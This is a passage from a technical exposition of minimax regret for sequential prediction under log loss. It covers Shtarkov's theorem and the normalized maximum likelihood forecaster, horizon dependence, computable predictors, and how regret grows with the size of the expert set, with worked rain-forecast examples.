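A weighted average of the experts' joint distributions is also a strategy, but adding it to F doesn't change any strategy's regret on any sequence. An average is never larger than the largest number in it, so if the weights w_i sum to 1, then Σ_i w_i f_i(y) ≤ M(y) for every y, and M stays the same. For instance, Laplace's rule is the uniform average of the constant experts, so adding it to them would not change any figure in the table.

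The same inequality means that a forecaster that plays such an average can never beat the best expert. Koolen and de Rooij show that its regret on any sequence lies between 0 and −ln w, where w is the weight of the best expert for that sequence. The forecaster with a regret of −1.763 on 0101 therefore cannot be an average of constant experts, whatever the weights.

Koolen and de Rooij use the term elementwise mixture for a different operation, which averages the experts' forecasts in each round with fixed weights. They note that this mixture does not adjust to which expert has done well. Its joint distribution can still give a sequence more probability than any of the original experts does. For example, if one expert always forecasts q = 0 and another always forecasts q = 1, giving the second a weight of 0.3 in every round produces the constant expert q = 0.3. Other fixed weights produce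 the other constant experts.

Switching enlarges the set in another way. Here the reference strategies follow one expert for a block of rounds and then another, and the comparison is with the best division into blocks. Starting from the same two certain experts, the hindsight likelihood of three sequences changes as follows:

| Expert set | M(0000) | M(0011) | M(0101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two certain experts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
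| With all averages of their joint distributions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| With all fixed-weight averages of their forecasts | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| With at most one switch | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| With any number of switches | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, switching produces an expert for every sequence, so the comparison is empty again. Limiting the number of switches avoids this. Over a year, two experts with at most three switches between them give about 16 million reference strategies, far fewer than the 7.5 × 10^109 possible sequences.

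Koolen and de Rooij give several reasons for wanting the larger set. The process behind the data may change, so different experts are best at different times. The experts may also learn at different speeds or occasionally predict badly. The best sequence of experts can then have a far lower loss than the best single expert, and a forecaster whose loss stays close to that of the best sequence will have a lower total loss even if its regret is larger.

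### All computable predictors

Limiting F to the strategies that a computer program could carry out leaves the minimax regret at n ln m for a fixed horizon n. Any particular sequence y of n outcomes can be written into a program, so for every y there is a computable expert that is certain of y.

Even over an unlimited number of rounds, a forecaster can have a regret bound against each expert. Suppose the computable predictors are listed as f_1, f_2, ..., with positive weights w_i that sum to 1, and p is their weighted average. Then p(y) is at least w_i f_i(y) for every sequence y of any length, so the regret against f_i is at most −ln w_i, as Sterkenburg shows. The weights must shrink towards zero along the list, so the bounds grow without limit. With w_i = 2^(−i), the bound is 0.69 for the first expert and 69 for the hundredth. No single bound holds for the whole set, which is consistent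 with a minimax regret of n ln m.

No program can compute this average. Sterkenburg adapts an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 to show that no computable forecaster can keep its regret bounded against every expert. Given any computable forecaster for two outcomes, we can build a sequence by computing its forecast in each round and choosing as the next outcome one to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. The forecaster then loses at least ln 2 per round. Since the forecaster is computable, so is the sequence, and one of the experts is a program that generates this sequence and forecasts it with certainty. That expert has zero loss, so the forecaster's regret against it is at least n ln 2 after n rounds.

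A program may be able to compute a probability only approximately, and may never determine whether it is exactly 1/2. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) handles this by computing each probability of a 1 to within 1/8. If the approximation is at most 1/2, the next outcome is a 1, and otherwise it is a 0. Either way, the forecaster gave the outcome a probability of at most 5/8, so it loses at least ln(8/5), or about 0.47, per round. The paper also notes that this argument does not rule out guarantees for a finite horizon or success against smaller sets of computable experts.

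The impossibility arises from requiring one computable predictor to succeed on every computable sequence. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* points out that each computable sequence has a predictor that succeeds on it. Even a very simple predictor can succeed on sequences whose beginnings are arbitrarily complex, provided they are all zeros from some point on.

Limiting the experts' computing time to roughly the forecaster's own does not remove the difficulty. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that an expert making the opposite forecasts with high confidence takes about as long to run as the forecaster. Averaging this expert with the forecaster produces a new forecaster, which has its own opposite. They argue that a forecaster should aim for low regret against methods it could plausibly have used,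 and that losing to a program with next year's sports results written into it is no cause for concern. This is a sensible principle for choosing F, but the forecaster they use to make it precise is incomputable, so it can serve only as an ideal.

Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, obtains a computable forecaster by restricting the experts to the primitive recursive predictors, which are roughly the programs whose loops each have a limit fixed before the loop starts. These programs always finish, and a single program can list them all, whereas no program can list all the computable predictors. Leshem scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the wrong outcome instead of by log loss. Under that score, the forecaster's excess loss per round against each fixed expert tends to zero on every sequence. No primitive recursive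 forecaster can achieve this, so Leshem's forecaster is not itself in the set. The set is also too large for practical use because it includes programs with extremely long running times.

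## Minimax regret: definition, exact value and optimal strategy

For a fixed expert set F and horizon n, every strategy has a worst-case regret, and the minimax regret is the smallest of these numbers:

R_n(F) = min over p of max over y of ln [M(y)/p(y)].

The minimum is over all joint distributions on the m^n sequences, including distributions outside F, and the maximum is over all the sequences. Some strategy has a loss that exceeds the best expert's by at most R_n(F) on every sequence, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller bound.

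The formula puts "min" before "max" because the forecaster commits to p before anyone picks y. If the order were reversed, the forecaster would know the sequence in advance and give it probability 1. Its regret would then be ln M(y), which is never above zero, so the reversed formula would not measure how hard forecasting is.

### The same number as a game of n rounds

The definition can also follow the course of the game. Let p_t be the list of m probabilities that the forecaster announces in round t. Then

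R_n(F) = min over p_1, max over y_1, min over p_2, max over y_2, ..., min over p_n, max over y_n, of ln [M(y)/p(y)],

where p(y) is the product of the probabilities given to the outcomes that occurred. We can read this from left to right. The forecaster picks the best first forecast, knowing that the worst first outcome will follow. It then picks the best second forecast for that outcome, knowing that the worst second outcome will follow, and so on to the last round. Koolen starts from this nested form and then switches to the single choice of a joint distribution, because that problem is easier to solve.

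The two forms give the same number because a forecaster in the nested game can choose a different p_2 for each y_1, a different p_3 for each pair y_1, y_2, and so on. A prediction strategy is a set of such choices, one for each past. Choices after different pasts do not restrict one another, so the best choices after every past together form a strategy, and its worst-case regret is the nested value. The single minimum is therefore no larger than the nested value. It is also no smaller, because a forecaster in the nested game could follow any strategy p and keep its regret within the worst-case regret of p.

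### Shtarkov's theorem

For most losses, nobody knows a formula for the minimax strategy that works for every expert set. Log loss has one. The hindsight likelihood M(y) would be the ideal joint distribution, since a forecaster with p(y) = M(y) would have zero regret everywhere, but its values sum to more than 1 as soon as F contains two different experts. The solution is to divide by the sum. Let

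S = Σ_y M(y),

the Shtarkov sum, and let

p*(y) = M(y)/S.

Statisticians call p* the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution. By Shtarkov's theorem, R_n(F) = ln S, and p* is the only joint distribution whose worst-case regret is ln S.

The theorem comes from data compression. Shtar'kov (1987), in *Universal Sequential Coding of Single Messages*, defined the redundancy of a code for each single message, whereas earlier work had averaged over messages, and proposed a coding method with one bound on this redundancy for all messages from a source with unknown statistics. In that setting, M(y) corresponds to an ideal file length of −log₂ M(y) bits. Barron and colleagues point out that no decodable code can reach this length for every file, because that would violate the Kraft inequality. Dividing M(y) by S makes every file log₂ S bits longer, which is just enough to satisfy the inequality.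 Likewise, a gambler who bets according to p* finishes with exactly 1/S of the best expert's money on every sequence.

The proof has two steps. For the regret of p*, substitute the definition:

ln [M(y)/p*(y)] = ln S.

The right-hand side does not depend on y, so NML has the same regret on every sequence, and its worst-case regret is ln S.

Now take any other joint distribution p. Both p and p* sum to 1 and they differ somewhere, so p(y) < p*(y) for at least one sequence y. For that sequence M(y) is positive, since p*(y) is, and

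ln [M(y)/p(y)] > ln [M(y)/p*(y)] = ln S.

The worst-case regret of p is therefore larger than ln S, so NML is the only optimal strategy. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi attribute this uniqueness to NML having equal regret on every sequence, and *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) attributes its optimality to the same property.

Proving a lower bound on regret does not require NML. Suppose some strategy p guarantees a regret of at most R. Then M(y) ≤ e^R p(y) for every y. Summing over all sequences gives S ≤ e^R, because p sums to 1, and so R ≥ ln S. *Entropic Strict Minimum Message Length and Its Connections to PAC-Bayes and NML* (2026) proves the bound this way. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* uses the equivalent fact that the largest of the ratios M(y)/p(y) is at least the ratio of the totals, S/1. In both arguments, the bound holds because the forecaster's probabilities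 sum to 1 while the hindsight likelihoods sum to S, so at least one sequence must receive a probability of at most M(y)/S.

NML is also the only distribution with the same regret for every sequence y. If M(y)/p(y) equals a constant c for every y, then p(y) = M(y)/c. Since p sums to 1, c must be S, so p is NML.

If M(y) = 0, NML assigns y probability 0, so NML and every expert have infinite loss and the difference between their losses is undefined. Such sequences can be left out of the maximum. Liu and colleagues let the forecaster announce any positive probabilities once every expert's loss is infinite.

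### What the sum measures

M(y) is at least the probability that any expert assigns to y, and each expert's probabilities sum to 1, so S is at least 1. No M(y) exceeds 1, so S is at most m^n. The minimax regret therefore lies between 0, its value for a single expert, and n ln m, its value if F contains every strategy.

Koolen describes S as counting the experts that are "essentially different" at horizon n. The count is exact if every expert gives probability 1 to a single sequence. M(y) is then 1 if some expert predicts y and 0 otherwise, so S is the number of distinct sequences predicted. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* uses this to turn its learner's minimax regret into a counting problem. If experts instead give positive probability to many sequences, they overlap, and S need not be a whole number.

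In the four-day example with all constant experts, the hindsight likelihoods are 1 for two sequences, 0.1055 for eight and 0.0625 for six, so S = 3.219 and the minimax regret is 1.169. The worst-case regret is 2.773 for the uniform forecaster and 7.601 for the forecaster that expects the weather to change. But on the alternating record 0101, where 1 is a rainy day, the forecaster that expects changes has a loss of 1.009, while NML has a loss of 2.773 + 1.169 = 3.942. Because NML has the same regret on every record, it never beats the best expert when S is above 1, even on records where other strategies do.

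### Constant experts over two days

The smallest interesting case has two outcomes, two rounds and all constant experts. As before, the best q is the observed frequency of rain.

| Sequence | Best q | M(y) | NML probability | NML loss | Best expert's loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.386 | 0.916 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.386 | 0.916 |
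| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |
| Sum | | 2.5 | 1 | | | |

The Shtarkov sum is 2.5, so the minimax regret is ln 2.5, or 0.916 nats. A gambler using these forecasts ends with 40% as much money as the best constant expert, whatever the outcomes.

We get the forecasts by dividing joint probabilities, as for any other strategy. The probability of rain on the first day is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. After a rainy day, the probability of a second one is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which lies between the forecasts of two simpler rules. One rule copies the best constant expert so far, which after one rainy day is q = 1, and has an infinite loss if the second day is dry. The other rule stays at 0.5 and has zero regret on 10 but a regret of 1.386 on 11.

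Working backwards through the nested game gives the same answer. Suppose the first forecast was 0.5 and it rained, and let r be the second forecast of rain. Rain on the second day gives a regret of ln 2 + ln(1/r), since M(11) = 1. A dry second day gives ln 2 + ln(0.25/(1 − r)). The first expression falls as r rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. This happens when 1 − r = 0.25r, so r = 0.8 and both expressions equal ln 2.5. By symmetry, the second forecast after a dry day is 0.2.

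The first forecast has to be 0.5 for a similar reason. If the forecaster announced 0.7 and the first day were dry, it would have given that outcome a probability of only 0.3. Even with the best second forecast, the lowest regret it could guarantee would then be ln(1.25/0.3), or 1.427.

The same reasoning solves the game for any expert set. For a past x, let W(x) be the sum of M(y) over all the sequences that begin with x. After a complete sequence this is M(y), and before the first round it is S. In each round the forecaster should make its probabilities proportional to the sums that the possible outcomes would leave:

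p*(j | x) = W(xj)/W(x).

Liu and colleagues give this ratio as the round-by-round form of NML. In the two-day game, W is 1 after the sequence 11, 0.25 after 10, and 1.25 after a single rainy day, so after a rainy first day the forecast probability of rain on the second is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

The formula also applies to a forecaster that has used some other strategy so far. If its forecasts gave the past outcomes x a probability p(x), the lowest regret it can still guarantee is ln W(x) − ln p(x). It achieves this by using NML's forecasts from now on, whatever its earlier forecasts were.

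### A third day changes the second forecast

With three days, the two records without a change of weather have M(y) = 1. The other six have one rainy day or two, and for each of them the best constant expert gives a probability of (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27. So

S = 2 + 6 × 4/27 = 26/9,

which is about 2.889, and the minimax regret is about 1.061. NML gives 9/26 to each of the two constant records and 2/39 to each of the others.

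The first forecast is still 0.5. The records that start with two rainy days are 111, with probability 27/78, and 110, with probability 4/78. After one rainy day, the forecast of a second is therefore (31/78)/(39/78) = 31/39, or about 0.795, compared with 0.8 in the two-day game. The forecaster has seen one rainy day in both games, so the forecasts differ only because the number of remaining days differs.

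| Horizon n | Shtarkov sum | Minimax regret | Forecast of rain after one rainy day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.500 | 0.916 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 2.889 | 1.061 | 0.795 |
| 4 | 3.219 | 1.169 | 0.791 |
| 5 | 3.510 | 1.256 | 0.789 |

The forecast keeps falling towards a limit of 0.75 as the horizon grows. A forecaster using NML must therefore know n before the second round. NML's joint distributions are not consistent across horizons, so no single strategy is minimax for every n.

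In this example, planning for the wrong horizon raises the regret only slightly. If the forecaster plans for three days but the game stops after two, it has given 11 a probability of 31/78, for a regret of 0.923, when 0.916 was possible. The forecaster might instead plan for two days and learn of the third only after the second. If the record is then 10, it has given that record a probability of 0.1. The sum W(10) is 8/27, so the lowest regret it can still guarantee is ln(2.963), or 1.086, when 1.061 was possible. Barron and colleagues also describe the dependence on the horizon as slight, and say that it affects most families of experts.

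### Which families escape the dependence

Bartlett and colleagues determined exactly which one-dimensional exponential families have optimal forecasts that do not depend on the horizon. In such a family, each expert treats the rounds as independent and uses the same probability or density in every round,

h(x) e^(θx − A(θ)),

where h and A are fixed functions and the number θ identifies the expert. Constant experts for rain form one of these families, apart from the two that are certain. Others include the Poisson distributions for counts and the Gaussian distributions with a known variance and an unknown mean.

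Many of these families have infinitely many possible outcomes. The Shtarkov sum then becomes an infinite sum or an integral, and it may be infinite, which cannot happen with m outcomes. For example, with Gaussian experts of variance 1 and a single round, the best expert for any outcome x is the one with mean x, which gives x a density of 0.399. Integrating 0.399 over the whole line gives infinity, so no strategy can guarantee a finite regret, and NML does not exist. *Entropic Strict Minimum Message Length and Its Connections to PAC-Bayes and NML* lists the usual remedies, which are to restrict the experts, to give some of them more weight than others, or to condition on the first few outcomes.

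Bartlett and colleagues condition on a short opening segment, which the forecaster sees without having to forecast it. In most applications one outcome is enough. The forecaster then divides M(y) by the total of M over the sequences that share the opening, a total that is usually finite. This conditional NML minimises the worst-case regret given the opening.

Its forecasts are independent of the horizon for just three kinds of family:

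- Gaussian distributions with a fixed variance and an unknown mean;
- gamma distributions with a fixed shape and an unknown scale, which describe positive quantities such as waiting times;
- Tweedie distributions of order 3/2, which describe the total of a random number of exponentially distributed amounts, such as a day's rainfall built up from separate showers.

Families obtained from these by a smooth one-to-one change of variable also qualify, including the Pareto and Rayleigh distributions. For a Gaussian with known variance σ², the forecast after k observations with average a is Gaussian with mean a and variance σ²(1 + 1/k), regardless of the horizon n.

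The proof starts from a simpler rule called sequential NML, which treats every round as if it were the last. After a past x, it gives outcome j a probability proportional to M(xj). Hedayati and Bartlett had shown that conditional NML does not depend on the horizon exactly when sequential NML is exchangeable, meaning that it gives the same probability to any two sequences that share the opening and contain the same later outcomes in a different order.

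The rain example fails this test by the third day. The short-sighted rule forecasts a 0.5 chance of rain on the first day and 0.8 after one rainy day. On the third day, it forecasts 1/(1 + 4/27) = 27/31 after two rainy days and 0.5 after one rainy and one dry day. It therefore gives 110 a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 4/31, or about 0.0516, and 101 a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.05. The rule is not exchangeable, because it gives these two records different probabilities even though both have two rainy days.

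Bartlett and colleagues find all the families that pass by writing the variance of an outcome as a function of its mean μ. They prove that this function must have the form (kμ + ℓ)² or (kμ + ℓ)^(3/2) for some constants k and ℓ. The Gaussian family satisfies this with k = 0, the gamma variance is proportional to μ², and the Tweedie variance is proportional to μ^(3/2). The variance is μ(1 − μ) for rain and μ for Poisson counts, and neither has the required form.

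All three successful families have an infinite Shtarkov integral, so in every one-dimensional exponential family where NML exists without conditioning, its forecasts depend on the horizon. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for arbitrary models, but the conjecture has to exclude some very small expert sets. If F contains only the expert certain of rain and the expert certain of dry weather, NML gives each of the two constant records a probability of 1/2 at every horizon. It therefore forecasts 0.5 on the first day and is then certain that each later day will have the same weather as the first. In other small sets, the forecasts do depend on the horizon. Suppose F contains three experts, who are certain that it will rain on no days, on the first day only, and on the first two days only. Over one day they predict two records, and NML gives rain a probability of 1/2. Over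 two days they predict three records, two of which begin with rain, and the first forecast becomes 2/3.

### The hardest random source

The dual game reverses the order of moves, so the source goes first. It chooses a probability distribution P over the m^n sequences and reveals P to the forecaster, but not the sequence Y that it will draw from P. Randomising matters because a forecaster who knew the sequence in advance could avoid positive regret.

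Log loss rewards honesty, so the forecaster's best reply is p = P, and its expected loss is the entropy of P, written H(P). The best expert for the sequence drawn has a loss of −ln M(Y). The expected regret is therefore

H(P) + E_P ln M(Y),

where E_P is the average over sequences drawn from P. The largest value of this expression over all sources P is again the minimax regret, and the source that reaches it is NML.

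To see this, write the expression as a single sum and substitute M(y) = S p*(y):

Σ_y P(y) ln [M(y)/P(y)] = ln S − Σ_y P(y) ln [P(y)/p*(y)].

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from p*, which is never negative and is zero only if P = p*. So no source can force an expected regret above ln S, and NML is the only source that reaches this bound.

Here are four sources for the two-day game with constant experts:

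| Source | Entropy | Average of ln M(Y) | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 00 or 11, equally likely | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Two tosses of a fair coin | 1.386 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| NML | 1.194 | −0.277 | 0.916 |

A source causes high regret if the forecaster cannot predict the record but some expert fits it well. The fair coin is the least predictable source, but half of its records are mixed, and no constant expert does well on those. The second source always produces a record that some expert forecast perfectly, but the forecaster knows the rest after the first day. NML best balances unpredictability against fit. As a source, it repeats the first day's weather with probability 0.8, so its days are not independent and it matches none of the constant experts that make up F.

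The dual game is convenient for proving lower bounds, because the minimax regret is at least as large as the expected regret under any source P. Under a fair coin, the expected regret over two days is 0.693, so no forecaster can guarantee less. For upper bounds, NML has the same regret on every sequence, so its average regret on sequences drawn from NML itself equals the minimax regret. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi bound this average with tools from probability theory.

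Liu and colleagues derive the value from the dual game, because the direct proof no longer applies when the forecaster also receives side information. They exchange "min" and "max" one round at a time, using a general minimax theorem that requires the best expert's loss to be finite on every sequence. To remove that condition, they add a small amount δ to every probability an expert gives, rescale, and let δ shrink to zero. Without side information, the identity above makes these steps unnecessary.

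### The cost of computing the forecasts

Computing the NML forecasts directly requires the long sums over possible futures described earlier. With t − 1 rounds past, W(x) has m^(n−t+1) terms, so the work shrinks as the game goes on. In a year of rain forecasts, the sum has 2^10 = 1,024 terms on the evening before the last ten days and two terms on the final evening. Each term may also take a lot of computation, since finding M(y) means searching for the best expert on y.

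Constant experts avoid most of this work because M(y) depends only on the number of rainy days. All the sequences with k rainy days have the same hindsight likelihood, and there are C(n, k) of them, where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient. With 0⁰ counted as 1, the Shtarkov sum is

S = Σ_{k=0}^{n} C(n, k) (k/n)^k ((n − k)/n)^(n−k).

For n = 3 the four terms are 1, 4/9, 4/9 and 1, which add up to 26/9. For a year there are 366 terms, compared with 2^365 in the direct sum. The forecasts simplify in the same way. If a of the first t − 1 days were rainy, W(x) is a sum over the number of rainy days among the remaining n − t + 1.

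Barron and colleagues found another exact method. Suppose the data affect the comparison between experts only through a summary that takes K different values. For constant experts the summary is the number of rainy days, and K = n + 1. Then M can be written as a weighted sum of K suitably chosen experts, with the same weights for every sequence. In the two-day game,

p* = 0.3 f_0 + 0.4 f_(1/2) + 0.3 f_1,

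where f_q is the expert that always forecasts q. This gives 11 a probability of 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.4, as it should. The probability of a past is the same weighted sum of the experts' probabilities for that past, so the forecaster never has to add up futures. The weights do depend on the horizon. For three days, with the experts 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, they are 7/26, 3/13, 3/13 and 7/26.

Some of the weights may be negative, which is why this is not an ordinary mixture forecaster. Barron and colleagues give an example with one round, three outcomes and three experts:

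| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −2/3 |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −2/3 |
| Expert 3 | 2/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 | 7/3 |
| NML | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |

These weights are unique, so no average with positive weights equals NML here. The forecasts are still ordinary probabilities. For constant experts with evenly spaced values of q, negative weights appear from n = 10. The weights become very large as n grows, so computing the forecasts requires subtracting huge numbers that nearly cancel. Barron and colleagues spaced the experts more closely near 0 and 1 and got nearly equal weights, except at the two ends.

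A forecaster that accepts a slightly larger regret can avoid the sums. The short-sighted rule, which treats each round as the last, uses only m values of M per round and does not require knowing the horizon. Its worst-case regret over three days of rain forecasts is 1.086, compared with the optimum of 1.061. Bartlett and colleagues cite a result of Kotłowski and Grünwald that, for general exponential families, this rule stays within a constant of the optimum for any horizon. Ordinary mixture forecasters are another common substitute.

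With continuous data, the Shtarkov integral alone can be hard to compute. Lau and Choi (2026), in *The Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Regular Non-Smooth Models*, calculate it by random sampling for methods such as the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients exactly to zero. They ran the sampler on a problem with 2,000 input variables. The computation required for its matrix operations grows with the cube of the number of observations plus the number of nonzero coefficients. Using the result to choose between models matched the predictive accuracy of cross-validation without setting any data aside. Model selection needs only the normalising constant for a complete data set, whereas a sequential forecaster needs a new W(x) for every outcome in every round.

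## How minimax regret grows with the expert set

Minimax regret depends on how much the experts in F differ as well as how many there are, because the Shtarkov sum S measures the number of essentially different experts. For two experts, S is close to 1 if they give nearly the same probability to every sequence, and it approaches 2 as they favour increasingly different sequences. Koolen also interprets S as the rate at which a finite list of representative experts must grow with n to stand in for an infinite set.

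### Finite sets

Suppose F contains N experts. For any sequence, the largest of the N probabilities is at most their sum, so

S = Σ_y max_f f(y) ≤ Σ_y Σ_f f(y) = N,

because each expert's probabilities sum to 1. The minimax regret is therefore at most ln N, whatever the horizon and the number of possible outcomes. It is at most 2.3 for ten experts and 13.8 for a million. Over a year of daily forecasts, a forecaster can keep its average loss within 0.04 per day of the best of a million programs.

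The bound of ln N for N experts is exact only if no two experts give positive probability to the same sequence, for example when each predicts a different sequence with certainty. In an example from *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data*, a learner answers questions about which of five students cheated. The learner knows of one cheater, and each candidate theory is a set of rules by which cheating spreads from one friend to another. Ten possible rules give 1,024 theories but only ten different lists of cheaters. If the questions distinguish all ten lists, the minimax regret is ln 10, or 2.3, while the bound based on the number of theories is ln 1,024, or 6.9. In a larger example, based on data about Florentine families, 2^40 theories reduce to 4,104 distinct sets of conclusions, which lowers the bound from 27.7 to 8.3.

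Experts that give positive probability to the same sequences count only in part. For two experts f and g, the larger of f(y) and g(y) is their average plus half their difference, so

S = 1 + ½ Σ_y |f(y) − g(y)|.

The second term is the total variation distance between the two joint distributions, which lies between 0 and 1. For constant experts that give rain a probability of 0.5 and 0.6, it grows with the horizon:

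| Horizon n | Shtarkov sum | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.100 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 1.256 | 0.228 |
| 100 | 1.69 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 1.999 | 0.692 |

One day's outcome gives almost no evidence about which of the two experts is better. Over 1,000 days, the experts concentrate their probability on almost separate sets of outcome sequences, so the minimax regret is close to ln 2.

Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat (2008), in *Coding on countably infinite alphabets*, prove that minimax regret never falls as the horizon grows. The best expert for a past x divides its probability f(x) = M(x) among the possible next outcomes j, so the values M(xj) sum to at least M(x). Summing over all pasts shows that S cannot decrease from one horizon to the next.

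The bound ln N can still be far above the minimax regret. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider two constant experts with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/(2n), where n is the horizon. At n = 100 these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.505, and the minimax regret is 0.039, compared with ln 2 = 0.693. For large n the regret is about 0.4/√n, so it tends to zero even though the two experts always differ.

### Constant experts

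The set of all constant experts is infinite, so ln N gives no bound. With two outcomes, the Shtarkov sum has one term for each possible number k of rainy days, C(n, k) (k/n)^k ((n − k)/n)^(n−k), which is the probability of exactly k rainy days under the expert q = k/n. No term exceeds 1, so S is at most n + 1, but most of the terms are much smaller than 1. Stirling's formula, k! ≈ √(2πk) (k/e)^k, gives their size. When we substitute it for the three factorials in C(n, k), the powers of k, n − k and n cancel, leaving

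√(n / (2πk(n − k))).

For n = 100 and k = 50 this is 0.0798, and the exact term is 0.0796. To add up the terms, let x = k/n. The sum of 1/√(k(n − k)) over k then approaches the integral of 1/√(x(1 − x)) from 0 to 1, which equals π. So S is approximately π√(n/2π) = √(nπ/2), and

R_n(F) ≈ ½ ln(nπ/2).

The error tends to zero as n grows:

| Horizon n | Exact S | Exact minimax regret | ½ ln(nπ/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
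| 10 | 4.660 | 1.539 | 1.377 |
| 100 | 13.210 | 2.581 | 2.528 |
| 365 | 24.617 | 3.203 | 3.176 |

The approximation to S is too low by about 0.7 at all three horizons, mainly because Stirling's formula fails near k = 0 and k = n. The same error matters less when S is larger.

Over a year, then, the infinitely many constant experts count as about 25, because random variation makes similar experts hard to tell apart. If it rains with probability q each day, the observed frequency of rain over n days typically differs from q by about √(q(1 − q)/n), so the record cannot reliably separate two experts that are closer together than this. At q = 1/2 the distance is 0.05 for 100 days and 0.005 for 10,000. The range from 0 to 1 contains π√n steps of this size, and S is that number divided by √(2π). Quadrupling the horizon doubles S and adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the regret.

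### Families with k parameters

The same reasoning applies to sets that need several numbers to identify an expert. If θ is a list of k parameters and each expert treats the rounds as independent and identically distributed, then under suitable conditions

R_n(F) = (k/2) ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √(det I(θ)) dθ + a term that tends to 0.

Each parameter contributes ½ ln n to the first part of the regret, because the number of distinguishable values of each parameter grows as √n. Doubling the horizon n therefore adds about 0.35 nats per parameter.

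The second part depends on the Fisher information I(θ), a k × k matrix that measures how sensitive the forecasts are to the parameters. If expert θ generates the outcomes, its own expected loss is the lowest, and I(θ) is the curvature of the expected loss around that minimum. For constant experts on two outcomes, I(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at q = 0.5 and about 101 at q = 0.01. It therefore takes far fewer outcomes to tell 0.01 from 0.02 than to tell 0.50 from 0.51. The integral measures the size of the parameter range by how easily outcomes distinguish neighboring experts, so relabeling the experts, for example by the odds of rain instead of the probability, does not change it. For constant experts the integral equals π, and the formula reduces to ½ ln(nπ/2).

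With m outcomes, a constant expert has m − 1 free parameters and the integral is π^(m/2)/Γ(m/2), where Γ is the gamma function. For three outcomes, such as rain, snow and dry weather, the integral is 2π and the formula becomes ln n. At n = 100 it gives 4.61, and the exact value is 4.73.

Koolen states the formula for "suitably regular" families. Jorma Rissanen proved it in 1996, assuming that the parameter range is bounded and that the best-fitting parameter varies around its true value in an approximately Gaussian way, uniformly over the family. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out that these conditions can be hard to check. The integral must also be finite, and the formula applies when k stays fixed while n grows. It can be badly wrong when there are more parameters than data. With 1,000 possible outcomes and 100 rounds, it gives a regret of about −650, although minimax regret is never negative.

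### Markov experts

For two outcomes, a Markov expert of order k has 2^k parameters, one for each context (the pattern of weather over the last k days). The expert acts as a constant expert on the days that share a context, and its probability in one context doesn't restrict its probabilities in the others. The forecaster can therefore play 2^k separate games against constant experts and add up the regrets.

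It does not know in advance how many days will fall in each context, so it cannot use NML in the separate games. A mixture forecaster described in the next section avoids this problem, with a regret of at most ½ ln n_s + ln 2 on n_s days, whatever n_s turns out to be. The numbers n_s sum to n, and because the logarithm is concave, the sum of the bounds is largest when every context has n/2^k days. This gives

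R_n(F) ≤ 2^(k−1) ln(n/2^k) + 2^k ln 2.

For fixed k, the first term is correct up to a constant that does not depend on n. It has the parametric form, with ½ ln n for each of the 2^k parameters, even though Markov experts do not treat the days as independent.

Over a year, the bound is 11.8 for k = 2, 61 for k = 5 and 223 for k = 8. The uniform forecaster's total loss is 253 on every record, so the guarantee for k = 8 is of little use unless the best expert's loss is very small. Longer memory lowers the best expert's loss on some records, but a forecaster gains from the larger set only if that reduction exceeds the increase in regret.

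### Covering numbers and entropy

Some expert sets have no fixed number of parameters, and others fail the regularity conditions. A more general method replaces F by a finite list of strategies that approximate its members, which requires a measure of distance. The distance that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi chose in 1999 compares logarithms of forecasts:

d(f, g) = [Σ_{t=1}^{n} max (ln f(y_t | y_1, ..., y_{t−1}) − ln g(y_t | y_1, ..., y_{t−1}))²]^(1/2).

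In each round, the maximum is over all pasts and all next outcomes. For example, if two experts' log forecasts always differ by 0.01, their distance over 100 rounds is 0.1.

The covering number N(F, ε) is the smallest number of strategies such that every expert in F lies within ε of at least one of them. Its logarithm is the entropy of F at scale ε. A smaller ε requires a closer approximation and usually a longer list. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound is

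R_n(F) ≤ min over ε > 0 of [ln N(F, ε) + 24 ∫_0^ε √(ln N(F, δ)) dδ].

Opper and Haussler proved a similar bound in 1997 for experts that use the same distribution in every round, but with an extra term of nε². The new bound does not have this term and also allows experts whose forecasts depend on the past.

The proof begins by fixing ε and choosing N = N(F, ε) strategies that cover F. It puts each expert into the cell of the nearest strategy, so any two experts in a cell are at most 2ε apart. Let S_i be the Shtarkov sum of cell i alone. The best expert for any sequence belongs to one of the cells, so S is at most S_1 + ... + S_N, and

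R_n(F) ≤ ln N + the largest minimax regret of any cell.

A forecaster can achieve this bound by computing the NML distribution of each of the N cells and predicting with their average. The average assigns every sequence at least 1/N of the probability that any one cell's NML distribution assigns it, so its loss exceeds that distribution's loss by at most ln N.

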